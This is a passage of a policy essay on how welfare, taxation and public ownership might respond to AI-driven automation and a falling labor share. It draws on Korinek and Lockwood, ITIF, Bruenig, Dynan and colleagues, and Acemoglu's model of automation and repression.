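Growth also reduces the number of people who qualify for help. When families' incomes rise past the limits for Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program, they lose their coverage. For example, a family might earn $40,000 and have public health insurance worth $8,000, available only to families with incomes under $45,000. A 15 percent raise would increase its pay to $46,000 but reduce its total resources from $48,000 to $46,000. If its pay doubled instead, the family would be better off even without the insurance, and the government would save $8,000.

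Whether lower benefit enrollment when incomes rise counts as a cut depends partly on how one defines poverty. Someone who thinks benefits should guarantee a fixed minimum can welcome the decline, but someone who thinks of need as relative will see a government doing less to narrow the gap between rich and poor.

With the extra growth, spending on programs whose budgets Congress sets each year would also fall as a share of GDP, from 6.1 percent in 2025 to 4.5 percent in 2056. These programs include rent subsidies, which would reach fewer households if rents rose faster than their budget.

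Congress has usually prevented this kind of shrinkage. Over the past six decades, neither federal revenue nor spending on benefits other than Social Security and the main health programs has shown a trend relative to GDP. Dynan and colleagues therefore think that part of the projected budget improvement may never appear. The record is mildly encouraging for poor people, but a steady share of GDP does not show that the money went to those with the least. Keeping that share steady also took repeated decisions by Congress, and much faster growth would require larger adjustments.

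### Taxes when wages shrink

The government would have to pay for those adjustments, and it now depends heavily on taxing work. If the labor share fell from 60 to 10 percent of national income, a 30 percent tax on pay would raise 3 percent of national income instead of 18. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, propose changing the main source of revenue in stages as machines take over more work.

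Taxes on consumption would replace taxes on pay as the main source of tax revenue once labor had lost most of its economic importance. Consumption taxes raise money from owners of capital without discouraging them from saving. For example, with a 25 percent sales tax, $100 buys goods worth $80 before tax. If the owner invests the $100 for a year at 5 percent, the resulting $105 buys goods worth $84. The return on saving is still 5 percent, whereas a tax on investment income would reduce it.

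In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the government divides the tax revenue equally among everyone, so people who spend little gain overall. Suppose spending before tax averages $50,000 per person and the tax is 20 percent. Each person receives $10,000. Someone who otherwise had $12,000 would pay about $3,700 in tax if they spent the full $22,000, leaving them about $6,300 better off.

They also favor taxing returns above the minimum that makes an investment worthwhile. The owners of land, radio frequencies or a unique set of data can earn such returns, and taxing those returns does not reduce the supply of these assets.

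Consumption taxes could later raise little revenue if AI systems used most of their output to build more machines, because people would buy little of it. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the AI systems' capital directly. A higher annual tax would give people more to consume now but slow the capital's growth. In a simple version of their model, the best annual rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often estimated at about 4 percent.

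They warn against taxing robots and computing power before then, because companies would build less of both. Until then, they would tax AI services only when the final customer buys them. In The American Prospect, Representative Greg Casar proposes a broader tax on tokens, the units of text in which companies measure AI use, and on the computing power behind AI models. The money would pay for a jobs program on the scale of the New Deal, and revenue would rise automatically as AI spread. But a clinic that used AI to cut its costs might have to pay the tax too, which would leave less of the saving for patients.

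The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wants faster adoption of AI, argues in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* that no such changes are needed. It starts with a labor share of 57 percent and annual tax revenue of $4.7 trillion, and calculates that for revenue to fall below that amount, the labor share would have to drop to about 52 percent after one year, 47 percent after two and 21 percent after ten. ITIF considers such a drop implausible because the share mostly stayed between 57 and 64 percent from the 1950s to 2023.

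That test is easy to pass because it requires only that revenue in dollars not fall. The growth rate in the calculation, a little over 4 percent a year, includes inflation. If the labor share did fall to 21 percent after ten years, revenue would still be $4.7 trillion, but that would be about 11 percent of GDP instead of 17. With inflation slightly above 2 percent a year, it would also buy about a fifth less than at the start, and more people would need help. However, the calculation understates future revenue because it leaves out the extra tax that owners would pay on their growing income from capital.

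A moderate fall in the labor share would probably not ruin the government's finances. If pay is taxed at 17 percent, the rate ITIF uses, a fall from 60 to 45 percent would reduce revenue by about 2.5 percent of GDP. A 15 percent tax on the additional capital income would recover most of that. The problem that Korinek and Lockwood describe becomes serious if labor income nearly disappears. Social Security could run short of money much sooner, because it relies on a tax on wages.

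### Whether existing programs are enough

Bruenig argues that AI requires no new kind of welfare policy. Americans already move from a job to joblessness more than 60 million times a year, and the same benefits can support them whether a machine replaced them or their employer went bankrupt. He recommends generous unemployment benefits, along with child allowances, child care, education and health care for everyone. Taxes on particular industries and more public ownership could limit the concentration of wealth.

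He also doubts that a few AI companies will take a huge share of national income. In March 2026, one service let customers switch easily among about 650 language models, and people with powerful enough computers could run many of them for free. Competition like this makes it hard to charge much more than a model costs to run. The gains could still go mainly to landowners or to the owners of businesses that replaced their staff with cheap AI. A special tax on AI companies would then miss most of those gains.

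The low poverty rates in countries such as Denmark support Bruenig's view that familiar programs can work. American programs would need large changes to achieve similar rates. Unemployment insurance usually replaces about half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. It leaves out many gig workers, and workers whose occupations are disappearing may need more than six months to retrain. Longer benefits would help them, but Dynan and colleagues cite evidence that the unemployed search harder as their benefits run out.

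Unemployment insurance also pays nothing to someone who finds a new job at much lower pay. Wage insurance replaces part of the lost pay. Under a federal program for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade, people aged 50 and over could receive half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. A clerk who went from $50,000 a year to $34,000 would have received $8,000 a year. Eligible workers were more likely to find jobs than similar ineligible workers, and the two groups' long-run earnings were not notably different. Congress let the program lapse, and people who lost their jobs after June 2022 are not eligible.

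These programs are for people who have lost a job. Someone who has never been able to work would depend on the other half of Bruenig's list or on disability benefits. Those benefits would fall behind other incomes as the economy grew if they rose only with prices. The editor who introduced Bruenig's essay in September left open whether the country will use the available tools.

### Public funds and shares for everyone

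If the public owned part of the machines, its income would rise with their profits, and Congress would not have to raise benefits each time. A government can own shares through a sovereign wealth fund, as Alaska does on a small scale, or give each person an account that holds shares, which is often called universal basic capital.

The research organization Epoch AI compares such plans by how much control citizens get over the capital itself. Under a basic income, their only control is voting for the politicians who tax and regulate companies. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state can also vote as a shareholder, and it receives dividends no matter where a company does business.

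Dynan and colleagues see other advantages in public ownership. A narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax, but selling off a public fund would meet more political and legal resistance. People may also feel that a dividend belongs to them in a way that a benefit does not. And companies work hard to reduce their taxes so that they can leave more for shareholders, who would include the public.

The government would first have to acquire the shares. If it borrowed to buy them, taxpayers would bear any losses. If it waited until AI companies sold shares on the stock market, much of the increase in value might already have gone to private investors. Politicians could also use a fund to reward favored companies. Individual accounts reduce that danger, but a family that could not pay its rent might sell its shares early and have none left when they became valuable.

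A small fund would do little to reduce poverty. If a $1 trillion fund paid out 4 percent a year, or $40 billion, each American would receive about $120. If AI made the fund five times as valuable, the payment would be about $590, compared with an official poverty threshold of $16,330 for one person. Paying the original $40 billion only to people who are officially poor would give each of them about $1,160.

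*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) was written for the DeepMind Institute, which belongs to the AI company Google DeepMind. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) It evaluates eleven policies on how much they would improve people's welfare, how much power they would give people, whether they would work in different economic scenarios and how feasible they are. A policy can do well on one test and badly on another. For example, shares give people more power than a monthly payment, but the government could start making payments sooner.

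A Google DeepMind research paper with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, uses a system of AI agents to assess 24 policies. It recommends starting with a negative income tax and targeted support for industry. The ranking depends on the AI agents' judgment, so it is a weaker guide than a trial or a country's experience.

A negative income tax suits people who have neither wages nor capital. If the guarantee is $12,000 and shrinks by 50 cents for every dollar earned, a person with no income receives the full amount, and someone who earns $10,000 receives $7,000. Payments stop at earnings of $24,000, so the program would cost far less than giving every American $15,000 a year, which Dynan and colleagues estimate would cost more than $5 trillion.

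Like the country's existing benefits, the $12,000 guarantee would fall behind incomes if it rose only with prices. Congress could instead set it as a share of GDP per person, so that it doubled when GDP per person doubled. Redistribution would then grow with the economy automatically, as long as revenue from the tax that paid for it kept pace.

### The case for jobs

Income support cannot replace everything people lose when they lose their jobs. Dynan and colleagues describe an experiment in a refugee camp in which work improved people's psychological well-being more than cash alone. Two-thirds of those with jobs were willing to keep working for a time without pay. Social expectations also matter. Long-term unemployed Germans became much more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, although they still had no job.

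Gene Sperling, a former White House economic adviser, argues in *Democracy* that policy should aim at human dignity and treat GDP growth only as a means to it. He points out that some of the gloomiest predictions about jobs assume record growth.

Abolishing payroll taxes would cut the cost of employing people by roughly 15 percent, but it would not save a job that a machine could do at half the price. It would also weaken the belief that workers have earned their Social Security benefits, and that belief helps protect the program politically.

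Government could also hire people directly, as the New Deal programs did in the 1930s. Construction now needs more skill and equipment than it did then, so Dynan and colleagues suggest jobs caring for children and older people. Many families will want such care but be unable to afford it. Such a program could help low-income households by paying the carers and by making care cheaper.

Public jobs would reach only some of the poor, because many poor people in families without a worker are children, retirees or disabled people. A guaranteed job could lift some of their families out of poverty, but a disabled person living alone would still need cash.

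### What voters and Congress have supported

Americans generally prefer jobs to government payments. In a 2026 poll by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, 54 percent wanted the government to respond to AI unemployment by "creating good-paying jobs", and 17 percent favored direct income support. Bruenig, who reports the results, adds that 49 percent supported a special tax on those who profit from AI.

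Support for cash payments may grow if jobs become scarce. A separate survey of 12,000 Americans, published in 2025 and cited by Dynan and colleagues, asked people to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work. Of those surveyed, 39 percent preferred a guaranteed public job, 31 percent preferred a monthly payment to every adult, and 6 percent wanted no general help from government. This survey offered different choices from the earlier one, so its higher figure for cash may partly reflect the wording.

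Recent American experience also gives reason to doubt that cash benefits would grow. Congress let the expanded Child Tax Credit lapse after a year. Noahpinion notes that the Biden administration's cash benefits never won broad support. Millionaires would have been easier to tax than billionaires, but they had become an important part of the Democratic Party's base.

In July 2025, Congress passed a law that cut taxes, food assistance and Medicaid. CBO estimated that August that the combined changes would cause the poorest tenth of households to lose about $1,200 a year on average, or 3.1 percent of their income, and the richest tenth to gain about $13,600, or 2.7 percent. The estimate counts health coverage as income, so the cash loss for the poorest households is smaller. The official poverty rate will not directly show the benefit cuts because it leaves out both food assistance and Medicaid.

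The same law required more adults to show that they work or meet another condition, such as training, to keep food assistance or Medicaid. These requirements could become harder to meet if AI reduced the number of jobs. The law shows that Congress can reduce help for the poorest households while the economy is growing, though a later Congress could reverse it. Earlier expansions of Medicaid and refundable tax credits increased that help.

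### If government no longer needs workers

Some researchers fear that automation will also make governments less willing to redistribute. A government that gets its revenue from machines has less need for healthy, educated workers to tax, and workers who are easy to replace gain little by striking. Trammell and Patel argue that ordinary people would lose political power after losing economic power, and that only spreading ownership of capital would prevent this.

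Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, study this danger with a mathematical model in which workers can revolt. Each company automates without considering the effect on political stability. As more income goes to capital, a successful revolt becomes more likely. A state that represents capital owners can respond by limiting automation, sharing some of the income or suppressing dissent.

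In the model, the state usually chooses repression, because repression lets the owners automate further and keep the gains. More capital then leads to more automation and more repression. The state does not choose repression when the threat of revolt is quite weak or the country has very little capital. Acemoglu and colleagues reach the same conclusions when companies can also create new tasks for workers. If the country starts as a democracy, owners become more willing to support a coup as capital grows.

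The prediction assumes that the state serves capital owners, or that they can take it over. In a secure democracy, people without jobs or capital still vote, and they could become the majority. Retired Americans mostly do not work, yet Social Security and Medicare are the best-protected benefits in the United States. Norway's government receives large oil revenues that depend on few workers, and the country remains a democracy with generous benefits.

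The example of retirees is only partly reassuring, however. Dynan and colleagues attribute the political strength of Social Security and Medicare to the belief that recipients earned their benefits through work. A generation that never found steady jobs could not make that claim, and neither can many of today's poor, whose benefits have less political protection.

Owners' growing influence is also a reason not to wait and see what AI does. By the time it was clear that most of the gains had gone to capital, Congress might no longer be able to pass the taxes it needed. Dynan and colleagues suggest that it could pass laws now for help that would start automatically. Aid for displaced workers might begin if unemployment stayed above a set level, and the government might start buying company stock if capital's share of national income rose past a certain point. The choice of trigger would matter,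 because the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work.
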